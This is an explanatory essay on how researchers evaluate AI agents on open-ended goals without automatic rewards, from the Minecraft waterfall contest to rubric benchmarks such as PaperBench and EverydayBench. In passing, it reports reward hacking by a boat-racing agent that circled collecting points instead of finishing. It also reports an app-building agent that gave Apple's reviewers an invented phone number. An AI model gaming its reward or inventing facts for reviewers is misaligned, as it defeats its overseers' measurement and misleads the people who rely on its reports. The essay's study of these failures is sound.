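# Evaluating AI agents on open-ended goals that have no automated reward

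## What it means to evaluate a goal that has no reward function

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, for example by writing software, searching the web, sending messages or playing a game. Developers usually measure how well an agent works by running a second program that inspects the result and returns a number. For many goals, such as "raise money for charity" or "write a good story", nobody has such a program. These goals are open-ended, meaning many different results could satisfy them and nobody wrote a complete test of success in advance. Someone still has to decide whether the agent did well, and developers may also want to train the agent on that decision.

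One example is MineRL BASALT (the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), a competition that researchers ran in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The agents played Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up and place blocks. In one of the four tasks, the agent started in the mountains with a water bucket, some cobblestone, a pickaxe and a shovel, and had five minutes to "build a beautiful waterfall" and then move to a spot from which to "take a scenic picture" of it (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*). Minecraft has no camera, so whatever is on the screen when the agent ends the game counts as the picture. The other tasks were to find a cave, to pen animals next to a village house, and to build a new house in the village's own style.

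### Why nobody wrote a reward for the waterfall

An agent's policy is the model under training or test, seen as something that chooses actions. In Minecraft, it takes in the current screen and picks the next key press and mouse movement. A reward is the number that training pushes the policy to increase. The 2022 competition had an introductory track with an ordinary reward, in which the agent had to make a diamond shovel. The software gave points for each new stage of the crafting sequence and 2,048 more for the shovel. This is a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the result, without human judgment. Researchers call tasks like the shovel "crisp" and tasks without clear criteria of success, like the waterfall, "fuzzy".

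Part of the waterfall task could be rewarded automatically, because a program with access to the game's internal state could probably check that water is running down a slope. But in the proposal that launched the contest, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) wanted agents judged on how pleasing the photograph was as well as on whether a waterfall existed, and nobody has a formula for a pleasing photograph. They argued that any hard-coded reward for a realistic goal is at best a rough proxy, meaning a measure that stands in for the quality people want. If the reward were the height of the drop or the share of blue in the final frame, an agent would learn to produce tall waterfalls or very blue pictures, whether or not the photographs were pleasing.

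An agent trained to score points in a boat-racing game learned to circle forever collecting bonuses without finishing the race. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Shah and colleagues attribute it to how training uses a reward function. The designer wrote the function as possibly flawed and certainly incomplete evidence of what they wanted, but training treats it as the full definition of good behaviour in every situation.

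### How people judged the waterfalls

So the organisers of BASALT used human judges. They recorded each submitted agent playing in a fixed set of game worlds. In each pairwise comparison, a judge watched videos of two agents in the same world and said which player was better overall, or called a draw. In 2022 the judges were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who had to pass a quiz on Minecraft and justify every verdict in at least 100 characters. The organisers read the justifications and threw out 417 answers that were duplicated, irrelevant or otherwise poor.

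The organisers used TrueSkill, a system Microsoft developed for matching players in online games, to turn the remaining verdicts into a ranking. TrueSkill keeps an estimate of each contestant's skill and of how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the skill estimate and a loss lowers it, and an upset moves it further than an expected result does. The uncertainty shrinks as matches accumulate. The organisers then rescaled the skill estimates within each task so that the average contestant scored zero.

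In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) published the 2022 judgements as a dataset of 3,049 comparisons. The comparisons took 65 workers a total of 273 hours and cost just under $15,000. The waterfall task accounts for 682 of them. Two of the organisers, both expert players, also did the tasks, as did an agent that pressed keys at random.

| Contestant | Average of four tasks | Waterfall only |
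|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.43 | 2.42 |
| Human expert 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.73 | 1.21 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| Organisers' baseline agent | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Random key presses | −1.35 | −1.29 |

The humans rank far ahead and the random agent comes last, as one would hope. But a rating of this kind has meaning only within the group of contestants that produced it. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a team called KAIROS scored 2.81 on the waterfall task, higher than either human expert scored a year later. This doesn't show that KAIROS built better waterfalls than people, because the 2021 pool had no human players, only other teams and a weak baseline.

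Any such measurement can be assessed for reliability and validity. Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same work agree. The organisers expected a second round of judging to produce a similar ranking, though not the exact scores, and collected many comparisons to achieve this. This did not fully work in 2021, when the top three teams finished so close together that Shah and colleagues thought a rerun might well reorder them. Validity is how far a measure tracks the quality it is meant to measure. Judges could agree perfectly and still reward the wrong thing, such as a brighter video.

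### What one verdict hides

The top agent, GoUp, combined learned and hand-written parts. Its makers noticed that every task involved walking around, finding a target and then doing the job. A pretrained Minecraft model did the walking, and image classifiers recognised the targets. The classifier for mountain tops was trained on 1,750 labelled screenshots. Scripts did much of the rest, such as pouring the water for the waterfall.

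Besides giving an overall verdict, the judges answered two factual questions about each player on their form: whether it created a waterfall, and whether it ended the video while looking at a waterfall it had made. They then judged which player moved more efficiently, which chose the better location, which took the better picture and which seemed more human. Each question expresses a criterion, which is one stated requirement that a judge marks as met or not met, or scores on a scale. A rubric is a list of criteria for one task, usually with weights.

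Milani and colleagues found that GoUp came close to the human players at creating a waterfall but struggled on every other criterion, including the location and the photograph. Someone who counted only waterfalls would have concluded that the task was nearly solved.

The form was not quite a rubric, though, because the organisers never added up the answers. They based the official ranking on the overall question alone, which asked for a holistic judgement, a single verdict on the whole result rather than a score computed from separate criteria. Nobody had to decide in advance how much a good view counts compared with having any water at all, because each judge decided that privately for each pair. This probably explains how GoUp could win the waterfall task by a wide margin with poor locations and poor pictures. Most of its rivals seem to have made no waterfall, and judges would prefer a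 badly placed one to none.

All this took a lot of human labour, and Milani and colleagues hoped that others would use their data to automate part of it by building a model judge, an AI model that grades the work of another model or agent. They wanted it for quick feedback during development and still required human judges for the final evaluation.

### The same task with the beauty taken out

No agent had come near the human players by 2023, and the field moved on to other methods. In October 2026, *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, by Ryu, Chen and colleagues, returned to the waterfall task. Its agent, Mirror, uses a video model trained on videos of people doing the task to predict what a competent player's screen would show next. A smaller model infers which keys would produce that screen. It learns to do this by playing, with no reward and no record of which keys the humans pressed.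 After five hours of playing the game, Mirror could make waterfalls.

Ryu and colleagues quote a version of the task with three words underlined: "beautiful", "aesthetic" and "nice". To compare methods fairly, they score it by a criterion that includes none of these words. A run succeeds if the agent places the water and the waterfall is in view in the final frame. This criterion is nearly the same as the two factual questions on the 2022 form, and it omits all the comparative ones.

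A success rate is useful because it doesn't depend on which other agents are being compared, so researchers can compare an agent from 2026 with recordings from 2022 without hiring another 65 workers. Across 11 game worlds, Mirror succeeded in 36%, as did GoUp, whose old recordings the researchers reused; people succeeded in 100%. The criterion is also less crude than a count of waterfalls. GoUp had made waterfalls at close to the human rate, but in some runs it poured the water and then stopped moving underneath it. It scored lower here because the picture has to show a waterfall.

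The new score leaves out everything the underlined words were for. A trickle over a two-block ledge, seen from up close, counts the same as a cascade framed against a valley. Mirror and GoUp tie at four worlds out of eleven, but we can't tell from this whose waterfalls people would rather look at. Ryu and colleagues describe Mirror's as similar to human ones, but they support this with example images and give no judges' ratings. The village house task suggests how much such a score can miss. The 2022 judges rated GoUp at 1.11 on that task and the two people at 2.34 and 2.28, yet in the 2026 scoring GoUp succeeds on 91% of houses, close to the 100% for people.

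The objective criterion also hides differences among agents that fail. UniTeam and KAIROS both score 0% on the waterfall under this criterion. In the 2022 comparisons, they had ratings of −0.10 and −0.32, well above the random agent's −1.29, so the judges saw differences among agents that all failed. A developer trying to improve a failing agent would want to know about those differences.

The objective criterion still required some judgement. Mirror has no key for ending the game, so the researchers had to decide what would count as taking the picture. They accepted either a signal from the video model or running out of time. That seems defensible, but a stricter reader could say that an agent that happens to be facing its waterfall when time runs out hasn't taken a picture.

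### The product, the run and the effect

One judge compared two players' attempts to make a waterfall. Neither had produced one worth discussing, so the judge graded how well they moved around instead. The judge explained that the player on the left couldn't get up the mountain, and that the one on the right hadn't finished either, but "at least they seemed to know how to navigate and move around."

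A verdict can be about the product, the run, or the effect, and it helps to keep these separate. The product is what exists when the agent stops, which here is the waterfall and its picture. The run is everything the agent did before stopping. The effect is what then changes in the world because of the product or the run.

The run sometimes matters only as a hint of the agent's skill, as it did for that judge, but in the village tasks it matters for its own sake because the instructions forbid harming the village. An agent could knock down a neighbour's wall, build a handsome house and finish with a tour that leaves out the broken wall, so a judge has to watch the run to catch the damage. Criteria about the run can mislead when used alone, since an agent that accomplishes almost nothing will also do little harm. Milani and colleagues suggest checking a set of judgements by looking at the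 random agent, which should do badly on everything except avoiding harm.

Effects hardly come up in Minecraft, where an agent's waterfall affects no real people, but they matter most for an agent that raises money for charity. Its appeal might be well written (product) and its conduct honest (run), and the charity might still receive very little, perhaps because few people saw the appeal. An agent could also raise a lot of money through spam. Shah and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside. They reasoned that participants in a contest should aim for whatever the judges will prefer, so a bias in the judges does no great harm. They added that a real application would need to ensure that the judges' verdicts correlate with real-world value.

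### Evaluating and rewarding

The 2022 judges assessed the agents after the teams had submitted them, and their verdicts decided who got the prize money without changing the agents. Evaluating means measuring a fixed system in this way, while rewarding means using scores to change the system so that it scores higher next time. The two are easy to confuse because the same form, judge or program can serve for both. A measure used for evaluation has to be accurate on the results that agents happen to produce. If it is used as a reward, it also has to stay accurate on results that nobody has seen yet, including odd ones that training reaches because they score highly, and it has to carry enough information to indicate how the policy should improve.

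In the 2021 contest, the team NotYourRL trained a reward model, a network that learns from comparisons which of two video clips deserves the higher score. They had no time to collect human opinions, so they generated the comparisons by rule: clips of a human player ranked above clips of the agent, the agent ranked above random play, and later clips ranked above earlier ones. The network predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. But when the team used it as the reward, the agent's behaviour did not visibly improve, so they left that version out of their submission. Shah and colleagues suggest that the good and bad examples were easy enough to tell apart but held too little information about the task. For example, a network can learn to recognise human play by how smoothly the camera moves, but training an agent on that network's scores would not teach it to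 make a waterfall.

The opposite danger is that a policy raises the score without achieving the goal. In the recordings, human players take 84 seconds on average to make a waterfall and click the right mouse button, which places blocks and pours water, roughly 20 to 40 times. Milani and colleagues recommend watching such figures during training, since an agent whose numbers are far from the human ones is probably doing something wrong. They also warn against using the figures as direct targets, because an agent rewarded for right-clicks could click repeatedly without making a waterfall.

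## What makes a goal checkable

A person takes about five minutes to judge which of two Minecraft waterfalls is more scenic, and each comparison in the 2022 contest cost just under $5. Three thousand comparisons are affordable at that price, but a million comparisons for a training run would cost nearly $5 million.

A goal is checkable to the extent that a given checker, which may be a program, a person or an AI model, can tell better results from worse ones within a given budget and deadline.

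Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) lists what people had required of a "well structured" problem, starting with "a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution" and a mechanical way to apply it. Applying the criterion must also take a practicable amount of computing, which depends on the solver's computing power and patience. In chess, the best move in any position is well defined because one could in principle follow every line of play to its end. Nobody can do that in practice, so a chess program picks the move that scores highest on an approximate formula, and it may still lose. Simon concluded that there is no sharp boundary between well structured and ill structured problems, and that problems become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver.

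Open-ended goals are different from "open-endedness", which is a separate field's name for processes that keep producing new things indefinitely, as biological evolution does. An agent that builds one waterfall in five minutes has pursued an open-ended goal, though it stopped after making one thing. A program that keeps generating new mazes forever is an example of open-endedness, even though anyone can check whether a given maze has a way out.

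### Verifier's law

Checking a result is often much easier than producing it. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in and moments to check. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (July 2025), calls this the asymmetry of verification and shows how much it varies between tasks. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some results are harder to check than to produce. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

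Under Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. More specifically, Wei ties the ease of training to five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. The checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
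4. The verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible, which Wei calls low noise.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

These conditions matter because a neural network learns through many small adjustments, each based on feedback on its attempts. Fast, parallel checking allows more adjustments, and accurate, graded feedback makes each one better informed.

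One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly guesses and checks, has tackled this problem. A short program can confirm that the eleven fit without overlapping and measure the outer hexagon, so it can quickly rank any two arrangements. Because the program can't confirm that an arrangement is the smallest possible, asking for a hexagon smaller than the current record makes the goal easy to check without changing the work involved.

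The low-noise condition covers both random mistakes and consistent bias. A checker's random mistakes mostly cancel out over many verdicts, but a consistent bias, such as favouring long answers, remains however many verdicts are collected. A policy trained on those verdicts will learn to write long answers.

People can also make a task easier to check by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key for a maths competition or a set of tests for a program. If the preparation takes effort K and each check then takes effort c, the average effort per verdict over n attempts is K/n + c. An answer key may take a lot of effort to write, but c is close to zero, so the key is worthwhile when there are many attempts. With expert judges, c stays high however many attempts there are. Wei gives "Name a Dutch soccer player" as an in-between case, because a list of famous players helps but may not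 include a correct answer.

Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark failing any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, few benchmarks contain hard-to-verify tasks, and we can't judge from them how much slower progress on such tasks would have been. "Proportional" is also imprecise, since nobody has a unit of verifiability. I would take the law to mean only that, other things equal, a task that is easier to check is easier to train on.

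In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Andrej Karpathy reaches a similar view from the history of computing. Traditional software automated tasks whose steps someone could specify, such as bookkeeping. Machine learning automates tasks whose results someone can verify, because training can search for a program that gets good results. Karpathy adds that the task must be resettable, so that the agent can practise by starting again from the beginning. Models can still improve at unverifiable tasks by imitating people or carrying over skills from other tasks, but Karpathy considers these routes weaker.

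### Four reasons a check may be missing

Tasks can be hard to verify in different ways. The post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares sorting tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. Of the reasons a task can lack a check, four matter most for open-ended goals, and better tools would remove some of these four more easily than others.

Sometimes nobody can state the requirement. An architect designing an original house starts with no definite test of success, as Simon observed, and notices things in a scale model that were not apparent from the plans. If people can recognize a good result, a tool can often learn to do so from labelled examples, as the winning Minecraft team's classifier did with mountain tops. If the clients haven't decided what they want, a tool can show them options, but they still have to decide.

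Checking may also take too much work. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Better tools are most likely to remove this obstacle, since an AI system that can look up sources reduces the work each check takes. One reader of *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to automate tasks that take a lot of work to verify much sooner than the other hard-to-verify ones.

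Other goals can't be checked in time because their results take too long to appear. No tool can observe the ten-year effects of a diet within a week. A tool can forecast them, and a good forecast is useful, but nobody can confirm the forecast until the ten years have passed.

Finally, the standard may be how people respond to the work. Unlike a bridge, which can fall even if everyone believes it will stand, a joke meant to get a laugh succeeds or fails by whether people laugh. If a model predicts that they will and nobody does, the model was wrong. Tools can predict people's responses or collect them more cheaply, but they can't replace them as the standard.

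### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and dangerous tests

Many AI researchers place tasks on a single scale from crisp to fuzzy, following a November 2024 post by Jan Leike on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) define the two ends in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. On a crisp task, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. On a fuzzy task, it is harder to specify what makes a result good, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do about what a research paper implies.

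Bowkis and colleagues also count recognising objects in images as a fuzzy task, although people easily agree on whether a photograph contains a bus. The only difficulty is writing down why the answer is right. Bowkis and colleagues therefore single out "hard-to-supervise" fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

The word "fuzzy" also conflates several of the four reasons. In *benchmarking real work* (May 2026), a task counts as fuzzy if its goal is unclear, or if the goal is clear but it is hard to check whether someone has achieved it. Better checking tools would help with the second problem but do little for the first.

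*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Charlie Griffin, 2026) describes tasks that are "unsafe to verify". For example, the most direct test of a new drug is to give it to patients, but a patient may die if the drug fails. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people. Griffin argues that research on aligning a superintelligent AI faces an extreme version of this trade-off, because the most direct test would be to release the AI and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

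A larger budget doesn't solve the problem with this check, which is the harm it would do. Better tools could make the safe tests more informative. Drug developers can learn how far to trust such tests by comparing earlier laboratory results with what later happened to patients, but nobody has a record of earlier superintelligent AIs to compare with.

Bowkis and colleagues add that science usually recovers from bad judgement because later results expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and they gave up this belief after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Their mistake was harmless in the meantime, but a mistaken judgement that an AI is safe could lead a company to deploy it before anyone found the error.

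Leike is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*, conceding that a good part of a year's work brought little progress on hard fuzzy tasks but pointing out that researchers have made much of alignment research measurable. For example, one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, and a third scores the result. This gives safe feedback about today's models. Leike agrees that current methods won't work in the same way once people can no longer understand what the models are doing, the situation that worries Griffin.

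### From a formal proof to a party

A formal proof comes closest to being fully checkable because it is written in a language so precise that a program can confirm that every step follows from the rules. Finding the proof can still be very hard. Simon noted that the programs of 1973 usually failed on difficult theorems, though Karpathy now lists mathematics among the areas where AI may be overtaking top experts. The check doesn't establish whether the theorem is worth proving, or whether its formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. It also rejects a nearly correct proof in the same way as a hopeless one, so it can't rank failed attempts.

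It is less clear what counts as a working app. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent build a breathing-exercise iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They counted publication as success. The agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it 10 days later. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and the agent had given Apple's reviewers an invented phone number. A test could easily have caught the broken switch if someone had thought to write one. Alperen Keles argues that choosing which facts to test is subjective, and doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system.

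A company culture document is hard to check for several reasons. The founders may be unable to say what a good one would contain, and its quality depends partly on how employees respond to it. Griffin suggests measuring it by its eventual effect on something like profit, but profit arrives late and depends on many other things. The task also isn't resettable in Karpathy's sense, because the company can't rerun the year with a different document.

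A research proposal has a clearer aim, which is for the research to turn out well, but checking this requires doing the research. When the aim is to make AI more capable, Griffin notes, a good idea eventually improves benchmark scores. Other ideas take longer to judge. According to *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, AI researchers commonly argue that even peer review often can't establish how much an idea will matter, and that only time and real-world impact can. AI systems that run experiments would reduce the work of checking, but we would still have to wait to see whether other researchers build on the results.

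A program can check whether a poem has fourteen lines and, with a pronunciation dictionary, whether they rhyme. Beyond that, success depends largely on how readers respond, and the poet may discover what the poem should do only while writing it. Simon saw the same process of discovery in designing a house and composing a fugue.

A party also depends on people's response, but that response is quick and easy to collect. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes four AI agents that chose the goal "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person". On 18 June 2025, 23 people came to the event in San Francisco. Anyone can count guests, and the agents fell well short of 100. The count doesn't show whether the guests enjoyed themselves, but the agents could ask them, and they sent out a feedback survey. However, they couldn't repeat the same party many times to practise.

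### Whether benchmarks favour checkable work

Kapoor and colleagues argue that "whatever is precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimize for". A benchmark task needs a precise specification and an automatic check. Developers can then use that check, or a similar one, as a reward, and some platforms are already used for both testing and training. Models therefore improve fastest on the kind of work in benchmarks. Work without an automatic check rarely gets into benchmarks and is harder to train on, so benchmark scores overstate how good models are at work in general.

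*benchmarking real work* applies this argument to HCAST, a set of software tasks that researchers use to estimate how long a job AI agents can complete. Long real-world software projects tend to be fuzzy, and test designers leave out fuzzy tasks. The post also reports that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand, but describes this evidence as anecdotal. Benchmarks can also underestimate agents. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a capable agent that fails because a website requires proof that the user is human.

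The argument is strongest for benchmarks with automatic checks. The Minecraft contest was also a benchmark, but using its human judges to provide a training reward would have been far too expensive.

A more serious objection is that a task with a checkable outcome can still require skills that nobody can check separately. An agent with an ambitious but clear research goal has to decide what to try first, what to abandon and how to spend its budget. If it decides badly, it will probably miss the goal, so the final score measures its judgement indirectly. On this view, making benchmark tasks longer is more important than making their goals less clearly defined.

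This works only when poor judgement affects the outcome that the benchmark checks. The broken sound switch did not affect whether Apple published the app. Code that is hard to maintain can pass every test on the day the agent finishes it. *Benchmarking real work* raises the possibility of using longer tasks, but accepts that they are expensive and that some fuzzy work, such as writing strategy documents, will remain hard to sample.

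Its main proposal is to reduce the time human grading takes. Engineers would save a copy of a project before starting real work, do the work themselves, and then have an agent attempt the same job from the saved copy. Having just done the job, an engineer could probably judge the agent's version in less than 5% of the time it took to create the task. If total grading time should roughly match the time a person needs to do the task once, 5% per grading allows about twenty gradings, which is enough to compare a handful of models but far too few to train one.

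## Splitting a goal into parts that can be checked

When a result is too large or complicated to judge at once, people often divide the question of whether it succeeded into smaller ones. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to reproduce published machine-learning studies, writing all the code from scratch. The researchers divided the question of whether an attempt had succeeded into smaller ones, typically hundreds per study, until they thought an expert could answer each in under 15 minutes. Grading an attempt by hand still took experts tens of hours, but each question was small enough to give to a model judge.

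### Splitting the work and splitting the verdict

Evaluators can split a goal in two ways. They can divide the work into sub-tasks, each ending in a milestone that someone can check, or they can judge the finished result by several criteria.

For an agent raising money for charity, the milestones might be choosing the charity, setting up a donation page, writing an appeal and sending it out. The criteria might be that the appeal is accurate, that nobody received spam and that at least $500 reached the charity. An agent could reach every milestone and still raise nothing. Milestones also assume a particular route to the goal, which criteria can leave open, so an agent that raised $5,000 by writing to one rich donor could miss the donation page milestone.

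Milestones show where a failing agent went wrong. *LH-Bench* (2026), a set of long office tasks, uses programs to check the intermediate and final files an agent produces. One task is to turn a web designer's drawings into working code. Experienced engineers wrote the rubrics for it, and every criterion must refer to something a grader can see in the agent's files or in the record of its actions.

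PaperBench combines the two kinds of splitting. Some of its questions check whether the agent wrote the right code, some whether the code ran, and some whether the results match the published ones. Matching the results would be enough to show that the agent had reproduced the study, but Starace and colleagues added the other two types of question so that an agent could earn partial credit for intermediate steps.

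This partial credit makes a large difference to the score. OpenAI's model o1 scored 43.4% on a cheaper version of the test that grades only the code, and 24.4% on the full version. The first score alone would make o1 seem much closer to reproducing the studies.

### How people write the criteria

Each PaperBench rubric is a tree. The top level is a statement such as "The core contributions of the paper have been reproduced." This is split into the separate contributions, then the experiments behind each one, and so on down to the "leaves", which a judge marks as 1 (met) or 0 (not met). One leaf requires the code to rescale a certain number to lie between 0 and 1 and then sort it into 32 bins. The rubrics for the 20 studies have 8,316 leaves in total.

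Scores then travel back up the tree. If a node has children with scores s₁, s₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, …, its own score is their weighted average:

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The weights reflect each part's importance to the study, which may differ from its difficulty. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the original study's authors. Even so, Starace and colleagues say many other rubrics for the same studies would have been equally valid.

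HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues released in 2025, tests how well AI models answer people's health questions. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a separate rubric for each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 different criteria in total, or about ten per conversation. These criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, following instructions and awareness of context. The benchmark also uses 34 standard criteria, which several physicians validated, for critical behaviour such as referring someone to emergency care. Criteria written for one conversation can fit that patient's situation closely, and the standard ones allow comparisons across thousands of conversations.

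Other researchers have a model write the rubrics, following rules that people set. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for small web apps in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*. The model first expands a short request into a fuller specification. It then lists the requirements, groups them into features, divides the features into items that could fail separately, and removes duplicates. Some items describe the page when it first loads, and others describe what should happen after a user clicks or types something.

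Criteria also differ in who or what should check them. In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set agents 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or comparing products on the live web. In one task, the agent searches public listings and recommends one to three studio flats. Many different sets of flats could be acceptable, so the rubric names no correct answer. At least three people agreed on the criteria for each task and assigned every criterion to one of three routes:

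- **A program** checks whatever it can settle from the submission alone. For the flats, it recalculates the monthly cost and the cash needed to move in, and compares them with the limits.
- **A source check** opens the web page that the agent cited and asks whether it supports the claim. Here the claims are the rent and the date the flat becomes available.
- **A graded scale** from 1 to 5 covers what requires judgement, such as whether the recommendation weighs the advantages of each flat sensibly. The rubric describes what a 1, a 3 and a 5 look like.

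A model judge receives the findings from the first two routes and then scores the main components of the result, about four per task. A failed source check therefore lowers a score but does not automatically fail the whole result. The researchers chose this because a single finding may matter little, for example when a cited page has gone offline.

In the earlier formula, K/n + c, writing a rubric is the preparation work K, which people do once for each task. Unlike with an answer key, c stays well above zero because someone or something still has to judge every criterion on every attempt. Starace and colleagues point out that a more reliable judge would not need the questions divided so finely, so better judges could also lower K.

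### What has to be true for this to work

Scoring a result by its parts will rank results correctly if three premises hold:

1. Someone can write down every requirement that matters.
2. A judge can assess each requirement without considering the others.
3. One fixed rule turns the separate verdicts into the quality of the whole.

Real tasks rarely meet all three conditions exactly. How much this matters depends on how large the resulting errors are and whether they affect the comparisons people want to make.

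### Requirements nobody wrote down

One EverydayBench user plans to buy a small cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent to visitors, and asks for a quick check of the market. The request doesn't mention the law, but if local rules forbid short-term rentals of whole homes, the plan fails however good the market is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol noted that the property must be legally eligible but never looked up the rules.

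Huang and colleagues could mark this down because their rubrics include unstated needs that a user would reasonably expect an agent to notice. Among four of the highest-scoring agents, missed needs of this kind account for more than a quarter of the components that fell short of full marks. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of research on rubrics, that unstated requirements also make up 39.4% of the criteria in ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of long research reports.

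People can write these requirements down once they think of them. EverydayBench tested its rubrics on good and bad sample results, and revised them until they accepted valid alternatives and penalised known failures. This works well for mistakes that agents make repeatedly, but less well for new mistakes in results that the rubric's writers didn't anticipate.

When a request could mean several things, Jin and colleagues have a model pick a simple default that a judge can test, and they show the agent the expanded request before it starts. This is fairer than grading the agent on hidden requirements, but it narrows the goal. If someone asks for an app to track habits and the expanded request specifies a weekly grid, an agent that chooses a better design would lose points.

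Chen and colleagues also describe a proof that no fixed list of criteria can work for everything. For any finite list, there is some true measure of quality that has zero correlation with the rubric's scores. The proof shows only that such a measure exists, not that anyone cares about it. This is a good reason to write new criteria for each kind of task, as PaperBench and HealthBench did, but it doesn't show that a rubric written for one study or one patient will fail.

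### Choosing work that code can grade

Another approach is to accept only tasks whose requirements a program can check. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of professional work. More than 250 experts submitted projects they had already finished, often after days or weeks of work. Engineers then wrote programs that compare an agent's output with the expert's, which the agent never sees.

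The comparison depends on the type of output. For figures from a company's financial filing, the program checks that each number matches the reference within a small tolerance. For a machined metal part, it simulates the cutting and measures how far the resulting surface is from the correct one. For a video game, it makes the same moves in the agent's version and the original and compares the results. Code does all the scoring in 93.2% of the published workflows.

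The rest involve things like rendered scenes and animations, which a model has to look at. The model answers only narrow questions, such as whether the map has the same layout as in the original game, and code combines the answers. Sun and colleagues reject any proposed task that can be scored only by asking a model whether the result looks right.

This shows that code can grade far more professional work than one might expect. Tasks graded this way can still be hard. The best agent in the June 2026 results earned full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks.

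The method also changes which tasks evaluators include. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because nobody could check the result objectively. In their preferred version, the agent has to reproduce an existing game with a particular piece of software. Both tasks require building maps and characters, but only the first requires deciding what would make a good game. In the second task, an agent would lose points for improving on the original map.

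For many jobs, using a reference to settle choices in advance leaves out little of the work. A machinist who receives a drawing is supposed to make that part, and an accountant reading a filing is supposed to find the figures in it. For open-ended goals, it leaves out a large part of the work, because those choices are what made the goal open-ended. High scores on this exam would show that agents can do skilled work to a specification, but would be weaker evidence of whether they can write a good specification themselves.

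### Parts that depend on one another

The second premise, that a judge can assess each part separately, can fail when the parts have to agree with each other. In another EverydayBench task, an agent had to plan a workshop around a photography exhibition. In its data file, the agent named one person from the exhibition's web page as the speaker, but it built the workshop document around a different person. A judge who read either file alone might see nothing wrong.

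When a result consists of two files, a rubric can include a criterion that they agree. But a result with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, so ten parts have 45 pairs. Writing a criterion for each pair is impractical, and it would still miss conflicts that only appear when three parts are compared together. Rubric writers usually include one general question about consistency instead, which requires the judge to consider the whole result again.

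Some parts also matter only if others succeed. A clear chart of an experiment's results is of little use if the experiment used the wrong data. PaperBench's rubrics list requirements before the ones that build on them, but don't record exactly which others each requirement depends on. Starace and colleagues suggest adding this information. Chen and colleagues describe research in which ignoring such dependencies gave agents credit they had not earned.

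According to the same survey, a judge's assessment of one criterion can also affect its verdict on another, and a longer list of criteria creates more opportunities for this. Having the judge assess each criterion separately reduces the interference but makes conflicts like the two-speaker example harder to notice.

Huang and colleagues ran two experiments that suggest how much splitting the verdict helps. They compared a version of their judge that gave one overall score, a second that used the rubric, and a third that used the rubric together with the programs and source checks.

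| Judge | Typical variation between repeated gradings | Planted errors found | Altered values found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 4.5 points | 80.7% | 74.2% |
| Rubric only | 2.6 points | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Rubric with programs and source checks | 1.4 points | 90.7% | 85.8% |

In the first experiment, each judge graded the same 50 results five times on a scale of 0 to 100, and the rubric made the scores more repeatable. In the second experiment, the researchers planted 472 errors in agents' claims and citations. A judge with only the rubric was only slightly better at catching them than a judge that gave an overall score, and it was worse when the error was a single altered value, such as a price. Adding evidence from the cited pages improved detection much more. So splitting the verdict seems to help most when some of the parts can then be checked better. The judge with both the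 rubric and the evidence also raised a false alarm on 11.7% of unaltered claims, and the researchers didn't measure this for the other two judges.

### Adding up the verdicts

An aggregation rule turns the verdicts on separate criteria into one score. The most common is the weighted sum, which adds up the weights of the criteria that a result meets and divides by the total weight of all the criteria. A gate is a criterion that a result must meet to score above zero. The alternative to an aggregation rule is a holistic judgement of the result.

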